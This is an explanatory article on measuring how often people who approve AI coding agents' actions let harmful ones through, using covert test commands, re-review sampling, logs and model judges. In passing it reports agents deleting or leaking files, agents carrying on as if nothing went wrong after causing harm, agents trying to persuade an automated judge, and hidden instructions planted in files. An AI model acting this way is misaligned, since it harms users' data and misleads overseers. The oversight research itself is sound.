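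Covert test items make bad actions more common, so they can make reviewers more vigilant than usual. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* shows how large this effect can be in breast screening. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital that relied on the laboratory test would underestimate its radiologists' miss rate at work by more than half.

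Even the 30% depends on which cancers the researchers chose. They deliberately covered a range of difficulty, and some of the cancers had been missed by a radiologist when the patient was first screened. With only 50 cancers, the interval around the 30% is also wide, from about 18% to 45%.

Frequent tests don't improve vigilance equally for all targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare T or a rare O. Adding extra trials with a T but none with an O made students better at finding the Ts in the regular trials, but no better at finding the Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain the difference.

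The students didn't need feedback to improve. In the last experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the extra trials and the other in 20%. Across the groups with and without feedback, the share of real targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Tests can therefore change people's behaviour even if they are kept secret and the results are never revealed.

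A programme that mostly plants file deletions could teach reviewers to watch for deletions without making them better at noticing a command that sends data outside the company. The score would improve, widening the gap between it and the reviewers' performance on other kinds of bad action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a wide gap of this kind in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

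Greater vigilance can also mean more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added enough openly announced test images to a simulated breast screening task to raise the share with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also wrongly flagged more harmless images, and were about as good as before at telling the two apart. If the same happened when reviewing an agent's actions, users would have more of their harmless requests refused.

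These experiments added far more targets than a team needs for measurement. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, adding 50 trials to 250 real ones raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting 246 test items among the 50,000 actions in the running example raises the share of bad actions only from 1% to 1.5%, which probably makes little difference. If only 0.1% of real actions were bad, the same 246 items would raise the share sixfold, so a team could spread them over several months. Planting them more slowly brings the result closer to reviewers' ordinary performance but delays the answer.

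### Keeping a test action from being carried out

Approving a test item must not carry out the harmful action it shows, such as deleting a database. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. In the breast screening study, researchers gave the inserted cases fictitious names and records, and blocked the results from becoming official reports. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, the system revealed that the case was a test.

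The safest design uses test items that cannot run, rather than relying on software to stop them after approval. If a team puts a working command in the queue and plans to intercept it, a single software fault could let the command cause the harm the team wants to measure.

A test item also mustn't interfere with the real request behind it. An airport screener who spots a fake weapon has to inspect the same bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real one. If a test command replaces the text of a real request, the reviewer needs to see the real request afterwards, whether they approved or rejected the test. Otherwise the agent might carry out an action nobody has read, or fail to carry out one the user wanted.

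Staff are more likely to accept tests if they know that testing takes place. All 14 radiologists in the breast screening study had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Chen and Howe told their participants about the added images because they thought a real clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, but the screening study suggests that radiologists can consent to testing in general without being told which cases are tests. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airport screeners said that projected images made their work more engaging.

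Using test results to penalize individual staff is more likely to cause resentment than using them to measure the whole checkpoint. Penalties also give staff a reason to warn one another about the tests, and they are hard to justify when a person has seen only a handful of test items. Measuring the whole checkpoint avoids both of these problems.

### The cost of measuring an 80% miss rate

Suppose a team wants to know the miss rate in the running example to within five percentage points. With test items, it can use the ordinary sample size formula:

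n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

Re-review takes much more work. If the second reviewer goes through all 1,500 rejections, the team knows that the first reviewer caught 100 bad actions. To get the miss rate to within about five points, it then has to estimate the number of bad approvals to within about 125 of the true 400. That is 0.26% of the 48,500 approvals, so

n = 1.96² × 0.00825 × 0.99175 / 0.00258², or about 4,700

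Correcting for the finite size of the log would reduce this to about 4,300. Re-reviewing only some of the rejections wouldn't save work. If the team re-reviewed 1,000 of them, it would need to re-review about 5,800 approvals to reach the same precision, because the number of bad actions caught would also be uncertain.

If building a test item takes 30 minutes and re-reviewing an action takes 10, the test items take 123 hours and the re-review takes about 1,040. Test items take less time because every one provides information about the miss rate, while re-review has to cover about 120 approvals to find one bad one.

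The times for building a test item and re-reviewing an action are both guesses. The team needs about 25 times as many re-reviews as test items, so test items take less time overall unless building one takes more than 25 times as long as re-reviewing one action. At 10 minutes per re-review, that limit is just over four hours per test item.

| What changes | Test items | Re-review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 123 hours | 1,040 hours |
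| Each test item takes two hours to build | 492 hours | 1,040 hours |
| The team samples risky approvals more heavily | 123 hours | 710 hours |
| Each re-review takes one minute | 123 hours | 105 hours |
| 10% of proposed actions are bad | 123 hours | 130 hours |
| 0.1% of proposed actions are bad | 123 hours | 4,250 hours |

The last two rows assume that the first reviewer is just as vigilant as before. When 10% of actions are bad, bad approvals are common enough that the second reviewer needs to read only about 575 approvals and 195 rejections. When 0.1% are bad, the second reviewer has to read about half the log, even after correcting for the log's finite size. The number of test items doesn't depend on the base rate, so it stays at 246. Test items are therefore most valuable when bad actions are rarest, but that is also when they are most likely to make reviewers unusually alert.

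### How long a re-review takes

Radiologists have averaged about one minute per re-review. Maurer, Brönnimann and colleagues (2020), in *Time Requirement and Feasibility of a Systematic Quality Peer Review of Reporting*, timed three radiologists as each checked the same 150 reports at a Swiss university hospital. Each check took 60.4 seconds on average, and times ranged from 5 to 245 seconds. Mammograms took 20 seconds on average, and abdominal CT scans took 90.

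At that speed, the roughly 6,200 re-reviews in the running example would take about 105 hours, slightly less time than building the test items. Checking a whole year's reports of the five types at the Swiss hospital would take about 1,220 hours. Maurer and colleagues consider that unrealistic given the shortage of specialists, but think checking a portion is feasible.

Re-review would probably take longer in most other work, because these reviewers could see the first report and someone had already loaded the scans and picked out the relevant images. A second reviewer of an agent's action may first have to find out what the user asked for and what the agent had already done. Reviews that ended in agreement took 55 seconds on average, while those that found the most serious kind of discrepancy took 144. The extra time adds little to the total when bad approvals are rare, but it gives a reviewer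 in a hurry a reason to agree.

The fastest of the three radiologists took 34 seconds per report and disagreed with five of the 150. The other two took over 70 seconds per report and disagreed with 16 and 19. The fastest was also the most experienced, and later scans or examinations didn't confirm some of the others' suspicions, so extra time didn't always produce a better answer. But the fastest may have overlooked real errors, which would make the estimate less accurate. A team can't tell which happened from the times alone, so it should measure how many bad approvals its second reviewer finds before asking them to work faster.

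### Reusing test items

Reusing test items can also reduce the work of making them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. On average, each image must have appeared several hundred times. Screeners couldn't simply memorise the images, because the machine put them in different bags and positions. A team checking agents could similarly write a template for a dangerous command and fill in the folder names and addresses from each session.

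Reusing test items yields less information per showing, because reviewers tend to make the same decision on the same item. If the correlation between those decisions is 0.2, 100 different items need about 390 showings to give as much information as 246 items shown once each. Building the 100 items would take 50 hours, compared with 123 hours for the 246. With only 50 items, the team would need over 12,000 showings, since repeating an item doesn't show how reviewers would respond to a different one. Reviewers may also tell one another what a frequently reused item looks like.

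### Using both methods

Each method can answer questions that the other can't.

| Question | Covert test items | Re-review of a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| What share of approvals are bad? | Can't answer | Answers directly |
| What share of bad actions does the first reviewer miss? | Answers for the kinds planted | Answers if the sample includes rejections |
| Are there kinds of bad action that nobody expected? | Can't answer | Can find them, if the second reviewer recognises them |
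| Do reviewers get worse during a long session? | Answers with a few hundred items | Needs thousands of re-reviews |
| Does the answer depend on a second reviewer's skill? | No | Yes |

A team that wants to estimate both the rate of bad approvals and the reviewer's miss rate can combine a modest amount of re-review with a modest number of covert test items. Suppose it re-reviews 1,000 approvals and finds eight bad ones, which implies about 388 bad approvals in the full log. If 246 test items give a miss rate of 80%, those 388 are about 80% of all the bad actions, so there were about 485 in total and the first reviewer stopped about 97. The work takes 290 hours and doesn't require reading any rejections. The number of bad approvals is still uncertain, but the miss rate is known to within about five percentage points for actions like the ones planted.

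Re-review can also help to show whether real bad actions are like the planted ones. Judging 300 rejections takes another 50 hours and, combined with the 1,000 approvals, gives an independent estimate that the miss rate is between 60% and 90%. If the test items gave a miss rate of only 30%, they were probably too easy or too recognisable, unless the second reviewer applied a stricter standard than the people who made the test items.

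The bad approvals that re-review finds can serve as models for the next set of test items. Copying their proportions would produce too many subtle items, because approvals include only the bad actions that the first reviewer missed, and the reviewer misses subtle ones more often. In the example with 300 obvious and 200 subtle bad actions, the approvals contain 210 obvious and 190 subtle ones. Dividing each number by the miss rate for its kind (70% and 95%) recovers the original counts. Eight bad approvals are too few for this calculation, so a team would have to pool several months of results.

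### Test items for the second reviewer

A team can put known bad items in the second reviewer's queue too, as at least two Welsh laboratories did with smears, according to Castanon. The team can then measure the second reviewer's sensitivity, which it needs to correct the bad-approval rate.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 70% to within ten points requires about 80 test items, which take 40 hours to build at 30 minutes each. Finding as many bad approvals by random sampling would take over 1,600 hours at 10 minutes per approval, and the reader would have to be better than the second reviewer.

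The team may not have to build new items to test the second reviewer. If the first reviewer approved 197 of 246 test items, those 197 are known bad approvals that can be reused. They are also better suited than fresh items because, like the real bad approvals, they have already got past one person. A fresh set would contain more easy items and so overstate the share of bad approvals the second reviewer catches.

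Adding 80 known bad items to 1,000 approvals raises the share of bad ones from 0.8% to about 8%. This will probably make the second reviewer more alert, which is useful here because the team wants to find as many bad approvals as possible. The measured sensitivity applies only while the queue keeps that mixture, and only to the kinds of action planted. The second reviewer may also raise more false alarms, so someone should adjudicate the flags. The team has to remove the known items before calculating the bad-approval rate.

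The test actions never ran, so their records contain no output, and a second reviewer could use this to identify them. Removing the output from every record in the queue prevents this, and is already necessary to hide the first reviewer's decisions.

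## Re-reviewing approvals of AI agents' actions

A second reviewer of an agent's action has a harder job than a second radiologist, who can look at the same scan the first one saw. A month after the action, a file the agent deleted is gone, and the log may show only that someone approved the action. A team therefore has to plan the re-review before the month under review begins, so that the evidence still exists when someone draws the sample.

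### What the approver had to go on

An agent may run hundreds of commands in one session and ask the user to approve many of them. Each decision is small, and the danger often depends on something outside the command. In Anthropic's example, pushing code to a repository is routine if the repository is the team's own and a leak if it is public. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether AI guard models detect such differences, using 40 scenarios, each with four versions that differ in authorisation.

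An approval prompt may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

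Among reports that included whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report damage they don't know about. For the same reason, an error rate can't be estimated from these reports, just as it couldn't be from volunteered cases in radiology.

### Finding the human decisions in the log

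The sample should be drawn only from actions that a person approved. Many actions never reach a person, so a team that samples from all allowed actions would mostly be measuring how many bad ones its rules and software let through. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or turned off approval prompts for some shell commands. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started by default in auto mode, in which software does the checking.

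Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide for administrators, describes a log that separates these decisions by source:

| Label in the log | Who decided | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| user_temporary | The user clicked yes, once or for the session | Human approvals |
| user_permanent | The user clicked yes and "don't ask again" | Human approvals |
| user_reject, user_abort | The user clicked no or dismissed the prompt | Human rejections |
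| config | A rule, a setting or the permission mode | Automatic decisions |
| hook | A script that the organisation added | Automatic decisions |

These labels work for ordinary interactive sessions. When another program runs Claude Code, later actions that match a saved rule also carry the user's label, so the team has to exclude those sessions or treat them separately.

A click on "don't ask again" is one decision that may let through hundreds of actions. The second reviewer should judge it as a standing permission, since the rule it creates may allow harmful actions even if the first command is harmless. The team also needs the log of decisions, because the log of completed actions contains no rejections.

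### What to store for a fair second judgement

The second reviewer needs five records, and an ordinary log can lack any of them.

| Record | Why the second reviewer needs it | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Shows what the user authorised | The log hides prompt text by default |
| What the approver saw | Shows which dangers were visible | The log stores the command, not the screen |
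| The exact action | A single option can make a command destructive | The log hides commands by default and shortens long ones |
| The state of the system | Shows whether there was unsaved work to lose, or whether a repository was public | It changes within minutes |
| The outcome | Shows what the action changed or sent | The agent's own summary may be wrong |

Anthropic's guide lists the defaults for the request and the action. Even with command logging on, the log cuts each value in a tool's input to 512 characters, so it could omit a dangerous line near the end of a long script. An organisation's own script can also change a command while approving it, so the team should keep both the version the approver saw and the version that ran. A separate tracing feature, off by default, records how long each action waited for a permission decision.

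An agent's own account is weak evidence of whether it made a mistake. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Version control, which programmers use to track changes to code, is better evidence, but it covers only selected files in one project, and 42% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm involved files elsewhere.

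Zhong and colleagues built a file system that fills much of this gap. It records every change in a journal and by default saves a snapshot after each command, so a user can review the effects before making them permanent. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The journal would also give a second reviewer a reliable record of file changes, but not of the consequences of an email or a leaked password.

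Complete records will contain passwords and private conversations, so the team should limit access to them and delete them after the re-review.

### Wrong at the time or wrong in its result

The second reviewer can apply two standards. They can ask whether the approver should have rejected the action given what the approver could see, or whether the action turned out badly. Suppose 1,000 approvals divide as follows:

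| | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on what the approver could see | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Reasonable on what the approver could see | 3 | 989 | 992 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The bad-approval rate is 0.8% by the first standard and 0.5% by the second, and only two approvals are bad by both. The six harmless mistakes might include a command that skipped a safety check it would have passed. The three unlucky approvals might include a routine build that ran malicious code from a package the project relied on.

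The first standard is fairer to the approver, but the second matters to whoever lost the data. A team that uses only the first could improve its score by putting less information in its prompts, since approvers can't be at fault for dangers they couldn't see. The three unlucky approvals are a reason to change the prompt, and retraining the approvers wouldn't prevent them.

The second reviewer mustn't know the outcome when applying the first standard. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in a final sentence saying how the patient fared. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in three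 cases out of four.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't work. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people let outcomes affect their ratings of a decision even though those asked felt they shouldn't. A safer procedure is to show the second reviewer only what the approver saw, record the reviewer's verdict, then reveal the outcome and ask for another verdict.

### What AI companies have re-reviewed

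The largest published comparison comes from Anthropic. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

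Neither figure is a bad-approval rate. Each counts sessions rather than approvals, and a manual session can include harmful actions that a saved rule allowed automatically. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions was flagged or how much harm the unflagged ones contained.

Even the comparison between the two modes depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each. If they flagged 2% of manual sessions and 6% of auto mode sessions, the serious cases among the flagged sessions would be 0.13% of all manual sessions and 0.14% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would vanish. These flagging rates are hypothetical, but the published figures don't rule them out. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions too, and weighting the results, would give an estimate of the rate of serious cases in each mode.

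Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in employees' sessions. Auto mode missed 17%, which corresponds to nine of the 52. The exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 8% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that everyone overlooked, which may be the hardest to catch.

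A second reviewer needs to check whether the user agreed to the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the software treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A written standard should therefore define what counts as permission, with examples.

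OpenAI has done something close to re-review without treating it as such. Its programming agent, Codex, works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that can give this approval instead of the user. They ran this second agent on a sample of requests from March 2026 that OpenAI staff had approved, and it approved 99.1%.

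Trębacz and colleagues present that figure as evidence of usability, so they count the other 0.9% as unnecessary friction. Some of those disagreements may have been bad approvals by users. If all of them were, and the software caught 90.3% of bad approvals, as it did with artificial cases of agents overstepping, the users' bad-approval rate would be about 1.0%. If none were, the rate would probably be close to zero. An expert could determine how many were bad by reviewing the disputed requests, about nine per thousand.

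### Sampling by workload

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends re-review more directly. It advises organisations to judge past cases again "under sufficient time and resources" and compare the results with what overseers catch under their normal workload. It also suggests limiting how much each person reviews and tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each request and the share of planted errors caught. It reports no trial of the method, so the evidence for it comes from other fields.

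A team can meaningfully compare careful judgement with judgement under load only if it knows how heavy the load was. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When software referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions, because the reviewer was fresher for those that mattered.

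The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue, so it isn't evidence that people tire at that rate. But Anthropic's paid testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Both results are reasons to record how many requests each person had already answered that day and to make heavy-load approvals a separate stratum. Without that stratum, a small sample might include too few late approvals to reveal a problem.

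### Using a model as the second reviewer

A model's main advantage is price. At an assumed two cents per judgement, it could grade all 48,500 approvals in the running example for $970. A person spending 10 minutes on each approval would need about 8,100 hours.

Reid and colleagues warn that a model judge can make the same errors as the system it is evaluating or agree with it too readily. This could affect Anthropic's session comparison. Auto mode runs on a Claude model, so any harmful action in an auto mode session is one that a Claude model allowed. If another Claude model did the grading, it may have judged some of those actions harmless, making the 2.4% figure too low. A grader from a different company would reduce this risk, though two models given the same incomplete record can still make the same mistake.

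What the model reads also affects how well it reviews. Before auto mode judges an action, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve, and the results of earlier actions, partly because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. Anthropic found that including both made auto mode worse at catching dangerous actions. A second reviewer who judges outcomes needs the results, so the model should grade the action before seeing them, as a person would.

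The model's input also shouldn't include anyone else's verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges checked the same database transfer, and one had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. Although both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, the judge that received the warning gave the transfer a failing score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

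The choice of model and the wording of its instructions can greatly change the result. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a small model judged both cases correctly in four of 24 linked pairs, and a larger model from the same family did so in 23. Turan had a model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-bound reviewer. Across 125 deliberately difficult actions, the pragmatic version rated 87 safe and the cautious one 45, and kappa for all three was 0.52. If a team rewrites the instructions from one month to the next, it could mistake the effect for a change in its approvers.

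For these reasons, people have to judge part of the sample, including approvals that the model passed, because its flags alone can't show what it missed. Prediction-powered inference can combine people's judgements with the model's, but the model is more useful here for sorting approvals into strata.

### A plan for one month

Suppose 40 developers approve the 48,500 actions in the running example and reject 1,500 others over 20 working days. Each developer approves about 60 actions per day. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what such a team could learn.

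Before the month starts, the team writes the standard, turns on full logging and checks that the records are complete. It tells the developers that some requests will be tests and that nobody will use the results to rank developers. It also decides that it will change the process if the lower confidence limit of the miss rate is above 50%.

During the month, the team plants 100 harmless copies of dangerous commands, tailored to each project. This raises the share of bad actions only from 1% to about 1.2%. The developers approve 80 of the planted commands, a miss rate of 80% with an exact 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%.

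When the month closes, the team removes the test items from the log, compares the number of human approvals with a separate count and freezes the list. The team uses a model from a different company than the agent's to grade every approval. Software then draws random samples from three strata: approvals that the model flagged or that match a list of risky commands, other approvals that came after a developer's first 50 that day, and the rest.

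The second reviewer receives the 1,000 sampled approvals shuffled together with 300 random rejections and the 80 test items that developers approved. The records show neither the first decision nor the outcome. A third person, who can't see the first decision or the outcome either, judges every flagged item except the test items, which the team already knows are bad. The second reviewer catches 60 of the 80 test items, so the team estimates the reviewer's sensitivity at 75%, with an interval from 64% to 84%.

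| Stratum | Approvals | Re-reviewed | Confirmed bad | Implied in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or risky | 5,000 | 350 | 14 | 200 |
| After the 50th approval of the day | 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 50 |
| All others | 33,500 | 450 | 1 | 74 |
| Total | 48,500 | 1,000 | 16 | 324 |

Dividing 324 by 0.75 gives about 430 bad approvals, or 0.89%. Two strata contain a single bad approval each, so the usual margin of error would be misleading. The gamma method, which suits small weighted counts, gives an interval from about 200 to 900 bad approvals, or 0.4% to 1.9%. Uncertainty about the second reviewer's sensitivity widens this interval slightly. One bad approval in 200 late decisions is too few to show whether workload made a difference.

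If the second reviewer can't judge some approvals because records are missing, the team reports two rates, one counting those approvals as good and one counting them as bad.

Of the 300 rejections, 18 were correct, which implies 90 correct rejections in the full log. Correcting for a sensitivity of 75% would raise that to 120, but the second reviewer probably catches more than 75% of these bad actions, because the first reviewers caught them too. The miss rate is then 78% to 83%, close to the 80% from the test items. The range of 200 to 900 bad approvals widens the miss rate to about 60% to 90%, so the agreement is reassuring but not precise.

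The second reviewer then sees the outcomes of the 1,000 approvals. Four approved actions that looked reasonable in the prompt did harm. All four were in the first stratum, where each sampled approval represents about 14, so the estimate for the month is about 57 such approvals. The team reports this estimate separately from the 430 and uses the four cases to redesign the prompts.

| Task | Hours |
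|---|---|
| Building 100 test items at 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Judging 1,380 items at 10 minutes each | 230 |
| Looking at 1,000 outcomes at two minutes each | 33 |
| Adjudicating about 50 flags at 20 minutes each | 17 |
| Total | 330 |

This is about 5% of the developers' working time, which few teams would spend every month. They could spread the same sample over a quarter instead.

The lower limit for the miss rate is 71%, so the team has to act. It might let software handle routine commands and ask developers only about the risky ones. Developers would then see fewer requests, but a larger share of those would be bad, so the bad-approval rate could rise even if developers became more careful. The team should therefore judge the change by the miss rate on similar test items and by the total number of bad actions that get through. That total includes bad actions that software approves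 without a developer, so the team also needs to re-review a separate random sample of the software's approvals.
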